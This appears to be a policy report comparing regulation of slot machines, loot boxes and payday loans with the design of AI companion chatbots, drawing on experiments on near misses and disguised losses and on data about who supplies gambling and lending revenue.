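# What the regulation of slot machines, loot boxes and payday loans teaches about the design of AI companions

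## Four products and the case for comparing them

Slot machines, loot boxes, payday loans and companion chatbots all attract the same complaint, that the seller profits when customers carry on for longer than they meant to. Regulators have decades of experience with gambling machines and short-term credit, and less with loot boxes. Companion chatbots, which are AI systems that act as friends or partners, are the newest of the four. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures by August 2026, many of which borrow from rules for social media. Whether borrowing makes sense depends on how similar the products are and how well the older rules worked.

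### What each product is and how it earns

A slot machine takes a stake, spins a set of reels (on modern machines, pictures on a screen) and pays out if the symbols form a winning pattern. Chance decides each result, but the odds favour the operator by a fixed average margin, so the operator's expected income is the stake times the margin times the number of spins. If a machine keeps an average of 10 cents of each dollar and a player bets a dollar every six seconds, the player makes 600 spins an hour and can expect to lose $60. At one spin every three seconds, the expected hourly loss is $120 at the same odds. In Scientific American's *How ‘Dark Patterns’ in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling*, Jamie Torrance, a psychologist at Swansea University, says slots have long been casinos' biggest earner because of this pace. Only seconds pass between bet and result, and some players sink into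 a trancelike absorption that researchers call "dark flow".

A loot box is a purchase inside a video game whose contents depend on chance. The player pays, often in a game currency bought with real money, and receives a costume, a weapon or a character, usually a common one. The publisher earns money on each box, and a player who wants one particular item may buy many. If the item appears in one box in a hundred, a player needs 100 boxes on average to get it, and about 37 per cent of players who open 100 will still not have it.

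A payday loan is a small, short-term, high-cost loan, usually due in full on the borrower's next payday. The lender charges a fee for each loan, and a borrower who cannot repay may pay a further charge to extend or replace it, which lenders call a rollover. In a hypothetical case, a lender charges $45 to lend $300 for two weeks. A borrower who repays on time pays $45 in fees, while one who rolls the loan over four times pays $225, on top of repaying the $300. The lender therefore collects five times as much in fees from the slower borrower, provided that borrower eventually repays.

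A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that maintains a personal relationship with a user. Some firms sell systems for this purpose. One of them, Replika, gives each user one customisable character with an animated body and its own room. Other systems become companions because of how people use them. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, counts ChatGPT as a companion when people turn to it for emotional support, and notes that many of these users started with work tasks and gradually came to confide in it.

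Companion firms earn money in several ways at once. Extra features usually cost $10 to $20 a month, and Replika charges for some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Character.AI, where users talk to a large cast of characters, offers basic chat for free and sells a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to Sacra's investor profile *Character.AI*. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through five popular companion apps and found that every one had an in-app currency, which users spend on things like items for the character or extra generated content. One of the five, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video advert each time the user opens a chat. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT's free tier.

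A casino earns on every spin, but a firm that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from one more message and has to pay for the computing. On that contract alone, its ideal customer subscribes and rarely logs in. The incentive to prolong use has to come from adverts, from currency that users buy in small amounts, or from the attachment that keeps them subscribed. Goutbeek emphasises attachment, which he regards as a form of lock-in. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, protests from users who had bonded with it led the company to restore it within days.

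### Variable reward, friction and vulnerability

This report compares the four products on three design features. Variable reward is a reward whose timing or size the user cannot predict. Removing friction means cutting the steps, delays or effort required to continue. Targeting vulnerable users means designing, marketing or timing a product to reach the people least able to refuse it.

Variable reward has the longest scientific history. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, studied how pigeons behave under different rules for when a response earns food, and kept each bird on a rule until its performance was stable. Under a fixed-ratio schedule, food might come after every tenth peck. Under a variable-ratio schedule, the required number of pecks changes from one reward to the next and only the average stays at ten, so any peck might bring food. Under an interval schedule,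 food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next peck collects it. Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, a textbook figure, shows that animals respond faster when reward depends on the number of responses than when it depends on elapsed time, and more steadily when they cannot predict it. A variable-ratio schedule therefore produces responding that is both fast and steady.

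A slot machine with a one-in-ten chance of some payout on each spin follows a variable-ratio schedule with an average of ten spins per payout. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (2022), Skinner called this schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". However, it explains persistence better than it explains addiction. 1Cademy's study card for psychology students, *Skinner's Claim on Pigeons and Pathological Gambling and Its Limitations*, mentions research on rats that challenges the idea that the schedule alone is enough to produce a pathological gambler.

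The table gives one example of each feature in each product. "Weak" means the example is indirect or disputable, and "missing" means there is no real example.

| Product | Variable reward | Removal of friction | Targeting of vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | A spin may pay nothing, a little or a jackpot | One button press starts the next spin | Weak: every player faces the same odds, so any targeting lies in siting and marketing |
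| Loot box | A box may hold a common item or a rare one | One tap buys a box with game currency | Publishers sell boxes in games that children play |
| Payday loan | Missing: the borrower knows the sum, the fee and the date | A rollover takes only the fee, while repayment takes the whole debt | The customers are people who run out of money before payday |
| Companion chatbot | Weak in conversation: random reply delays, unprompted messages | Instant, agreeable replies at any hour | Weak: sign-up questions about mental health |

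The chatbot's variable-reward cell needs qualifying, because the clearest examples lie outside the conversation. Among the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, the clearest case is Linky, which has slot-machine mini-games and "gacha" draws, where users spend currency on random cards of varying rarity. A regulator could remove these gambling games without changing the conversation. The examples within the conversation are weaker. Scientific American reports that companion apps insert random delays before replies, and that Claire Boine, a law researcher who tried Replika, received an "I miss you" message two minutes after downloading it. Generated replies also vary in quality, and a user may keep typing in the hope of a touching one, but a human friend's replies vary too. Experiments are needed to show whether the variation in a chatbot's replies affects people as a payout schedule does.

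Friction is the closer match, although it means something different here. Less friction in a purchase means faster spending, while in a friendship it means that the other party never tires, seldom disagrees and asks for little, which is how Demanuele and Arai describe the appeal in *AI companions*. Tiredness and disagreement can end conversations between people. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) identified agreeable responses and instant feedback as contributing design elements in the user accounts it analysed. Companion apps can also be hard to leave. Rauh and colleagues found that four of their five apps gave unclear information on how to unsubscribe. When they told the characters that they would delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked them to defend the decision.

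The evidence on chatbots so far shows who uses them, but not whether firms target vulnerable people. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users, 12 per cent said they came to cope with loneliness. A firm that sells companionship will attract lonely people whether or not it targets them. Replika's long sign-up survey is more suggestive, because it covers users' desires and mental health and so gives the firm the means to treat vulnerable users differently. Proving targeting would require evidence that a firm uses such answers to keep users or sell to them. Betting apps are a better example of targeting than slot machines. Torrance worries about lapsed customers who are trying to quit and receive "limited time" offers of free bets.

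Payday loans have no variable reward, but they belong in the comparison because they show that customers can return repeatedly without it. Borrowers come back out of need. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* found that some chatbot users sought gratifying exchanges, while others sought relief from loneliness or stress. A user who opens the app every night because the evenings are unbearable may have more in common with the borrower than with the gambler, and a ban on unpredictable rewards would do little to help either one.

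### Who draws the comparison, and what they want from it

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that courts apply products liability, the body of law that holds manufacturers responsible for injuries from defective goods. She thinks two kinds of defect recognised by that law could apply to companions. A companion whose design maximises engagement and encourages dependence could count as defectively designed, and a firm that knows its product harms vulnerable users should at least warn them. Judges would then work out case by case what a safe companion is. The argument requires software to count as a product in law. In a TechRadar interview, *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool*, she cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US case over a companion chatbot, as a ruling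 that it can.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026), a law professor at Seton Hall University, proposes that legislatures set safety requirements for companion bots. Bernstein starts from the premise that no company can make a safe bot alone, since it would lose to competitors who pursue engagement. A recall regime, which takes dangerous designs off the market, would set the same safety floor for every company. Gambling firms draw the opposite conclusion from much the same premise. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association, a trade group, told Scientific American that friction in legal betting apps risks driving customers to illegal operators. Both could be right, because a safety floor binds only the firms within the law's reach. Researchers can measure how many customers go elsewhere.

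A narrower proposal draws on the psychology of gambling. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that legislators might restrict or prohibit addictive features such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. A California bill contained such a clause in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, in its analysis *SB 243* (2025), described the clause's target as a "variable reinforcement schedule". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its own *SB 243* (2025) analysis, interpreted the clause as also covering unsolicited "I miss you" messages. Legislators dropped the clause before the bill became law.

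In laboratory terms, an "unpredictable interval" is a length of time, whereas a slot machine pays out according to the number of plays. California's draft covered both, because it added rewards "after an inconsistent number of actions". A rule that mentions only intervals lets a firm argue that it doesn't cover rewards based on the number of messages.

Most of these authors use social media as their precedent, and Gordon-Tapiero adds cigarettes. Social media is an odd choice for learning which rules work. Demanuele and Arai themselves say that its safeguards came only after the harm was widespread and left many problems unsolved. Gambling machines and payday loans have a much longer record of regulation, including failures.

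### The case against borrowing rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes most of these ideas. Its analyst, Ambrose, argues that legislators are reusing measures that did not work for social media. Children get round time limits by opening extra accounts or using a parent's, and most people ignore warning labels. Loose definitions of a companion also cover customer-service bots on shopping sites. Ambrose rejects the word "addiction" for chatbot use, and with it the analogy to tobacco, because all cigarettes contain the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another.

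She is right about tobacco, but her point suggests that gambling and credit are better precedents. Slot machines contain nothing toxic. Their harm depends on speed, stakes and odds, and a regulator can change any of these without banning the machines. Chatbots seem similarly adjustable. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, finds that signs of behavioural addiction differed with the role the chatbot played, and recommends stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic partner.

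Ambrose accepts that loot boxes, random tokens and daily log-in rewards exploit children's inability to see the manipulation, and that a chatbot which unlocks rewards after enough conversation could make a child lose sleep. Yet she prefers parental controls to Colorado's HB 1263, which prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals. Such controls protect only the children whose parents switch them on, and in gambling few young people use the optional tools available to them. Lia Nower of Rutgers University, whose team analyses every sports bet in New Jersey, finds that only around 1 to 4 per cent of people under 25 use any of the betting apps' safety features. Parents setting limits for a child are, however, in a different position from gamblers setting limits for themselves.

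Free speech poses a harder problem for the comparison, because a chatbot's reply may be speech, unlike a slot machine's spin. Ambrose expects time limits on chatbots to face lawsuits under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution. A rule about how a chatbot may respond to a goodbye would also govern its words, whereas a stake limit only caps how much money a gambler can bet.

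Much of the rest of the dispute is about facts. People disagree about which rules for gambling machines, loans and loot boxes changed what firms and customers did, and which ones firms evaded with products that had the same effect but fell outside the rule's wording. They also disagree about which rules would still work on a conversation, where there is no stake to cap and no debt to fall due.

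## Laboratory experiments on slot machine features

Regulators who ban a slot machine feature assume that it leads people to play longer, bet more or misjudge their losses. Researchers can test that assumption in experiments by changing one feature, keeping the odds the same and observing what players do.

Many of the experiments try to explain the trancelike absorption that the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll observed in some Las Vegas slot players. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she described gamblers who cared more about continuing to play than about winning. She also interviewed machine designers. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) quotes one of them, Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming, who told her that the player's perception is "that you're winning all the time, when you're really not". Fieldwork is a good way to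 learn what playing is like but a poor way to find out which feature causes the absorption, since a player in a casino meets all of them at once.

### Near misses

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. It gives no information about the next spin, because a random number generator determines each spin separately.

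Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested near misses on a computer-simulated two-reel slot machine. Forty student volunteers played 60 spins each. The player chose the picture needed to win on half the spins, and the computer chose it on the rest. One spin in six won 50p, two in six stopped one place away from a win, and the others missed by more. After each spin, the volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the picture themselves, near misses pleased them less than other losses did but made them keener to continue, by about 0.4 standard deviations as estimated from the reported test statistic. When the computer had chosen, near misses reduced the wish to continue. Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistake a near miss for a sign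 of growing skill, which it would be in target practice.

A second group of 15 people played 180 spins in a brain scanner. Near misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, two regions that also responded to wins. This happened whether or not the player had chosen the picture, so the brain response alone does not show that someone wants to keep playing. Neither experiment could show that near misses prolong play, because every volunteer played a fixed number of spins.

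*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed the experiments that measured how long people keep playing, and found problems with the most cited ones. In one, people played a simulated machine for money. After the wins and near misses stopped, those who had seen near misses on 30 per cent of spins played another 10.3 spins on average, compared with 5.9 for those who had seen them on 15 per cent and 6.7 for those who had seen them on 45 per cent. But individual results varied so widely that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. In another experiment, a near miss came before every win, so a player who saw a near miss had a 75 per cent chance of winning on the next spin. This made it sensible to keep playing after a near miss, but near misses on ordinary slot machines don't predict wins. Attempts to repeat the early findings mostly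 failed.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test on 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on about one play in five. After 300 plays the wins stopped. Some students then saw extra near misses in place of the wins, and the others saw a pattern that looked less like a win. Among the 178 students who got that far, those who saw the extra near misses did not keep playing significantly longer than the others (f = 0.11, where 0.25 counts as a medium effect). Two experiments with pigeons showed no clear effect either.

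This null result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers planned their sample to detect a medium effect and could easily have missed a small one. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no effect" by only about 2.4 to 1. A further pigeon experiment also casts doubt on the method. The birds learned that a coloured signal meant food, and pecked at it, but seeing the signal more often did not keep them responding once the food stopped. If a reliable signal of food fails this kind of test, the failure of near misses is only weak evidence that they have no effect. Pisklak and colleagues accept that the same doubt applies to the earlier positive results. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, suggest that the test may have missed the effect because it used still symbols instead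 of spinning reels.

Later experiments measured the next decision instead of the whole session. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, repeated Clark's rating task online and added two measures of behaviour. Near misses again made players want to continue, but these players rated them as more pleasant than other losses, whereas Clark's had rated them as less pleasant. In two further samples of about 170 people each, Palmer (2023) found that players started the next spin sooner after a near miss and bet more on that spin. Larger bets raise the expected loss even if the session doesn't last longer.

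A stated urge to gamble does not always lead to a purchase, however. Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, gave 138 students two scratch cards, one of which won $5. The last game on the second card was either a near miss or an ordinary loss. Students rated their urge to gamble at 35 out of 100 after the near miss and 26 after the loss. The researchers then offered them another card for the $5 they had won. In the near-miss group 16 per cent bought it, compared with 21 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A single near miss is a mild test, since real cards often contain several, but the result is a reason not to treat ratings as a measure of behaviour. The same applies to experiments that ask chatbot users whether they want to keep talking.

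The evidence still supports the claim that near misses make people want to continue and can affect the speed and size of the next bet. The stronger claim, that they keep people playing for longer, remains unproven.

### Losses disguised as wins

Modern video slots let a player bet on many lines at once, each a different path across the reels. Suppose a player bets 5p on each of twenty lines, £1 in total. If one line wins and pays 40p, the player has lost 60p on the spin, but the machine still flashes the winning symbols and plays a chime while the counter adds up the prize.

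To find out how often this happens, Dixon and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain the design documents of the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. They worked through all 259,440,000 possible results. The table shows what a player can expect from 100 spins.

| Lines bet on | Spins returning at least the stake | Losses disguised as wins | Spins returning nothing | Spins with winning sounds |
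|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 82.1 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 72.9 | 27.1 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 67.4 | 32.6 |

If the £1 machine followed the fifteen-line rates, a player would hear winning sounds on about 33 of 100 spins but get back at least the stake on only about 14. The other 19 or so spins with winning sounds would be disguised losses, which at 60p each would cost the player about £11.

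Betting on more lines does not improve the odds. Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2011), in *The maximum rewards at the minimum price*, demonstrated this with a toy machine with 36 possible results. A player who bets on one line receives a payout on 4 of the 36 spins. With five lines the number rises to 18, but 13 of these are disguised losses. The player gets back 91.7 per cent of the money staked in both cases, but five lines cost five times as much per spin, so the average loss is five times as large. Players tend to bet on as many lines as the game allows, according to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*.

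Dixon and colleagues tested how people respond to disguised losses on a real Lobstermania slot machine. They recruited 46 students who had not played casino slots in the past year, and got usable skin readings from 40 of them. The students bet $3.75 a spin on fifteen lines and averaged 138 spins over two 15-minute sessions. Electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a standard sign of arousal. Disguised losses produced about the same skin response as wins, and a larger one than ordinary losses. The effect was modest, with the type of result accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation in the analysis. Heart rate, however, slowed noticeably only after real wins.

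Arousal might be a reaction to the lights and noise, and it does not show what players believe about their money. In a later experiment, Dixon's group asked players how many times they had won. According to Stop Predatory Gambling's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013), participants won 28 times on average but estimated 33 wins after playing with the sound off and 36 after playing with it on. Players therefore overestimated their wins even without sound, and sound increased the error. The experiment's write-up, *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, concludes that sound may be integral to disguising losses as wins.

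Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) tested whether negative sounds could reveal losses that slot machines disguise as wins. People played a simulated machine with the usual winning sounds after disguised losses, and a version with negative sounds instead. Players normally pause after a win before they spin again. With negative sounds, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses, and in some conditions they also gave lower estimates of how often they had won. The experiment is useful to a regulator because it tests a remedy as well as a harm, and the remedy leaves the odds and payouts unchanged.

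Near misses can also distort how many wins players report. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review by Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), lists two studies in which players who experienced near misses reported significantly more wins. But disguised losses are easier to define in a rule, since anyone can compare the payout with the stake. A conversation with a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

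### Speed, autoplay and stop buttons

Faster play raises the expected loss per hour, so slowing a machine down should save players money. Experiments can show whether players make up for a slower game by betting more or staying longer, which would cancel out the saving.

*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, a critical review, describes a laboratory study in which 62 people played a simulated machine at different speeds. Speed made no overall difference to the average bet or to enjoyment, and players did not prefer the faster version. But in the fast version, players at risk of gambling problems bet significantly more than players without problems. These results give no sign that people bet more to compensate for a slower game, and they suggest that speed may matter most for at-risk players.

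Experiments with actual limits disagree about whether slowing play helps. Harrigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharpe and others that tested three changes to existing slot machines: slower reels, a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10, and banknote slots that took only smaller notes. Only the lower maximum bet looked likely to reduce harm. However, King-Parker and Sharman cite a 2022 online roulette experiment in which a speed limit reduced spending. Roulette is a different game, so this result does not overturn the first, but it makes it hard to dismiss speed limits because of one trial.

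Practice also affects how fast people play. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) describes a study in which 60 students who had never played slots completed three sessions of 200 spins, about a week apart. With practice they played faster and changed their bets less often, both within a session and from one session to the next. They also paused longer after large wins, so they were still noticing the results. An experiment with a single session of a few dozen spins would miss most of this change. *Winning and losing in online gambling* found that real gamblers playing online also varied their pace, spinning again more quickly after a loss than after a win.

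The closest match to Schüll's absorbed gamblers comes from an observational study of 33 amusement arcades in England, which the review of speed includes. Regular players made up to 100 plays in ten minutes and seemed to be on "automatic pilot". Only the "nudge" feature, which prompts the player to move a reel, interrupted them, and only briefly. This suggests that a forced decision can break the absorption, although observation alone cannot rule out other explanations.

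Autoplay runs one spin after another without a button press. In the experiments described here, players started each spin themselves, so the results do not transfer directly to autoplay. Near misses motivated Clark's volunteers only when the volunteers had made a choice, so autoplay might weaken that effect. But autoplay also removes the moment between spins when a player could decide to stop.

Stop buttons let players halt the spinning reels, but on the machines that Harrigan and colleagues describe, the result is settled when the player presses "spin", so the timing of the stop doesn't affect it. Stange and Dixon mention a study of these buttons in which players who thought near misses reflected their skill also scored higher on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence a chance event. This is a correlation, and people who already believe in their own skill may like pressing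 the button.

### What the laboratory leaves out

For one of the larger recent experiments, reported in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) recruited 990 people in Britain who had played online slots. Participants earned a £5 bonus by retyping codes, so that the money would feel like their own, and could then keep it or gamble it at 30p a spin. Some had one game theme and others could switch between four. Having the choice made no clear difference to how long they played. The researchers had also expected people to quit after losses, but players were more likely to carry on after a loss than after a win.

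The average participant made only 18 spins, and about a quarter made none. For good ethical reasons, the researchers had excluded anyone with a high score for gambling problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about the people regulators most want to protect. Other studies have the same gap. Only three of the 15 brain-wave studies in the review *Neurophysiological correlates of near-wins in gambling* compared problem gamblers with other people.

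Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to risk money they need for rent. Clark's volunteers could not lose any money. In *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines* (2025), 24 recreational gamblers played with virtual credits and competed for a place in a ranking. Small stakes could hide an effect that appears when losses hurt, or exaggerate one, since people may be more casual with money that isn't their own.

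Absorption is especially hard to reproduce in a short session under observation. *SAFESLOT* (2026), a protocol for studying absorption and craving, puts participants in a virtual-reality gambling room with a working slot machine. It fixes every spin at three seconds to keep conditions equal, so it cannot show whether speed contributes to absorption.

Newall and colleagues cite an analysis of over 40,000 online gamblers in which eight game features together explained only 7.7 per cent of the variation in how many bets people made. Removing any one of these features is therefore unlikely to transform how most people gamble, although a small average effect can coexist with a large effect on vulnerable players.

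There is strong evidence that disguised losses lead players to overestimate their wins, which is enough to support regulation aimed at preventing machines from misleading people. Britain has acted on this evidence by restricting how online slots may present such spins. Few experiments support lower maximum bets and slower play, but betting less per spin and playing fewer spins per hour reduces expected hourly losses. There is good evidence that near misses have a brief effect, but poor evidence that it lasts. The case for rules on autoplay and stop buttons rests mostly on plausible reasoning. A regulator who wants to shorten sessions or reduce total losses would therefore learn more from studying what happened after such rules took effect than from more short experiments with student volunteers.

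## Survey and account data on who pays and who is harmed

Researchers use surveys and account records to find out who supplies a casino's income, because experiments on students betting small sums cannot show this. Surveys can cover spending with every firm, but they depend on respondents remembering and honestly reporting what they spent. Account records are accurate, but they usually cover only one firm, and on their own they do not show whether a big spender can afford the spending.

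### Gambling

A small group of gamblers supplies much of the money spent on gambling. Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), in *Gambling consumption and harm*, reviewed six studies of how concentrated this spending is. In one study, the top 4.2 per cent of gamblers by spending accounted for half of the total spent. Problem gamblers, meaning people whose answers to a screening questionnaire indicate serious gambling harm, were 2.8 per cent of gamblers and accounted for 18.8 per cent of spending.

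Out of 1,000 such gamblers, 42 would be top spenders and 28 would be problem gamblers, but only about 12 or 13 would be both. Checking only the top spenders would therefore miss more than half of the problem gamblers, and about seven in ten of the people checked would not be problem gamblers. Even if all the problem gamblers' spending were part of the half that comes from top spenders, top spenders who are not problem gamblers would still supply at least 31 per cent of the total.

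Kesaite and colleagues cite a study of online account data in which people with gambling problems supplied over 70 per cent of revenue from casino games. Spending also appears more concentrated among troubled gamblers in casino games and slots than in lotteries. But the studies measure concentration differently, and some group people at moderate risk with problem gamblers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 18.8 and 70 per cent is due to the games themselves.

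The best-known British figure also doesn't separate problem gamblers from those at risk. According to a speaker in a December 2025 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), a House of Lords committee found that 60 per cent of the gambling industry's profits came from 5 per cent of customers, who were either problem gamblers or at risk. Those customers would each generate about 12 times the average profit per customer. The concentration is believable because this is almost the same ratio as in the study of the top 4.2 per cent.

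The Lords returned to the subject in September 2026, when the House of Lords Liaison Committee concluded in *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) that the industry relies heavily on a small proportion of higher-spending customers and makes disproportionate profits from people in deprived areas. The committee recommended a comprehensive advertising ban, which the government rejected in November (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*). Critics had complained that the committee relied on a disputed survey (Bjoerck, 2026, *Industry challenges evidence behind Lords' bid for gambling ad ban*). Operators' account records could settle how concentrated spending is without any survey, but they do not show what led the heavy spenders to spend so much, so they would not settle the case for an advertising ban.

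Some evidence links high spending to financial trouble. In July 2026 Britain's Gambling Commission defended its plan for financial checks on high-spending customers by saying that they are two to five times more likely than other customers to have debt problems, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026). This ratio can mislead without the base rate. If 3 per cent of other customers had debt problems, the rate among high spenders would be between 6 and 15 per cent, and most high spenders would still have none.

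Whether a regulator should concentrate on heavy spenders also depends on how harm rises with spending. The regulator can leave everyone else alone if only the heaviest spenders come to harm, but a limit for all players makes more sense if harm rises steadily from the first pound. Kesaite and colleagues found five studies in which risk mostly stayed low and then climbed steeply, but several of these treated spending bands of unequal width as equal steps. Even if harm rose in exact proportion to spending, plotting people who spend £10, £100 and £1,000 at equal distances along the axis would make the straight line look like a steep curve. The two studies that avoided this problem found that risk rose steadily, or rose early and then levelled off. Two studies are limited evidence, but they don't support the idea that moderate gambling is safe.

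### Loot boxes

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Severity accounted for about 5.4 per cent of the variation in loot box spending (η² = 0.054), but only 0.4 per cent of the variation in spending on other in-game purchases, where buyers know what they will get.

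Another survey, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, replicated the link. It also reports the industry's response, in which the ESRB, which rates games in North America, compares loot boxes to baseball cards, and an Australian trade body compares them to Kinder Surprise chocolates. These comparisons do not explain the correlation, and would be more persuasive if people with gambling problems also spent unusually large amounts on baseball cards and Kinder Surprise.

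The correlation is not enough to work out how much of a publisher's revenue comes from problem gamblers. That share also depends on how many of them play and how much they spend compared with everyone else, so it could be large or small for a correlation of the same size.

It also doesn't establish the cause. Loot boxes might cause gambling problems, people with gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes, or a shared trait such as impulsiveness might lead to both. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

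| Explanation | Link with other in-game purchases | If a game removes its loot boxes | If researchers follow players for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes cause gambling problems | Weak | Fewer players develop gambling problems | Buyers with no gambling problem develop one later |
| Gamblers are drawn to loot boxes | Weak | Problem gamblers spend less in the game | Gambling problems come first |
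| Impulsive spending drives both | About as strong | Problem gamblers buy other items instead | No consistent order |

The weak link with other purchases is evidence against a general tendency to overspend. So is a study of the game Heroes of the Storm, whose publisher removed loot boxes. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that players with gambling problems then spent significantly less in the game, with larger percentage drops among those with more severe problems. Someone who simply overspends in games would have bought something else. However, in one analysis the drop among problem gamblers was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and without that correction low-risk gamblers also appeared to spend less.

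This leaves open whether loot boxes create gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Following the same players over several years can help by showing which came first, but the order can mislead because children can buy loot boxes years before they can legally enter a casino. A child with a strong taste for games of chance would probably buy loot boxes first and gamble later, even if the boxes had no influence. A longitudinal study would therefore need to compare children who started with similar tastes. Zendle and Cairns think there may be good reason to regulate in either case, and they are right that a publisher profiting from existing gambling problems is also a concern. But removing loot boxes would prevent new gambling problems only if loot boxes cause them.

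### Repeat borrowing

The records on payday loans are far more complete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, used its supervisory powers to obtain lenders' files. Burke, Lanning and colleagues (2014), in *CFPB Data Point*, analysed more than 12 million loans from 30 states. Borrowers renewed 82 per cent of them, meaning that they rolled the loan over or took another within 14 days of repaying it.

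Burke and colleagues grouped each first loan and its renewals into a sequence, and found that 36 per cent of sequences ended when the borrower repaid the first loan. Only 15 per cent ran to ten loans or more, but those sequences contained half of all loans. The 82 per cent figure therefore does not mean that 82 per cent of borrowers get stuck, because a few heavy borrowers can account for most of the loans. For example, if eight borrowers take two loans each and two others take ten each, those two account for 20 of the 36 loans. Since every loan carries a fee, they also pay more than half of the fees if the loans are the same size.

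At a typical charge of $15 per $100, a borrower who takes the same loan seven times pays $105 in fees for every $100 borrowed. Sequences of seven or more loans contained 62 per cent of all loans, which fits the CFPB's announcement that most payday loans go to people who end up paying more in fees than they originally borrowed. Few borrowers gradually reduced the debt, and in more than 80 per cent of sequences with more than one loan, the last loan was at least as large as the first.

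The median number of loans per borrower depends on the sample. New borrowers took a median of six loans over 11 months. When Burke and colleagues instead started with everyone who had a loan in the first month, the median was 11 loans over the year, because long-term borrowers are more likely to be in debt in any given month. The records cover about a year and do not link loans from different lenders, so they understate the total borrowing of anyone who uses several lenders.

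British bank-transaction data show a similar pattern. *Detecting Consumers' Financial Vulnerability using Open Banking Data* (2023) distinguishes occasional from persistent use of payday loans and finds that borrowers tend to stay in persistent use for months before leaving it.

### Do borrowers know what they are getting into?

Long sequences of loans could mean that borrowers were too optimistic about repaying, or that they expected to borrow again and did so anyway. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*. Their 2020 working-paper version describes the experiment in detail.

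From January to March 2019, recruiters in 41 of a large lender's Indiana stores asked customers to take a survey. Customers estimated the chance that they would take another payday loan, from any lender, within eight weeks. The researchers then checked a state database that records every payday loan. They got usable answers from 1,205 people, about 9 per cent of those who borrowed from the stores on survey days. These people resembled the lender's other customers in income and loan size.

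On average, borrowers estimated a 70 per cent chance that they would borrow again. In the control group, which received no reward for staying out of debt, 74 per cent did. The average estimate was close, but customers with three or fewer loans in the previous six months, roughly a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were about right.

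The researchers had also asked 103 academics, regulators and other experts to guess the result. On average, the experts guessed that borrowers would be 30 points too optimistic, but the actual error was 4 points. Allcott and colleagues think that borrowers learn, since each loan costs real money and makes it clear whether they managed to stop. But they compared people with different histories and did not follow beginners as they gained experience. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) also cites evidence that overconfidence can persist despite experience, as it does among investors and managers.

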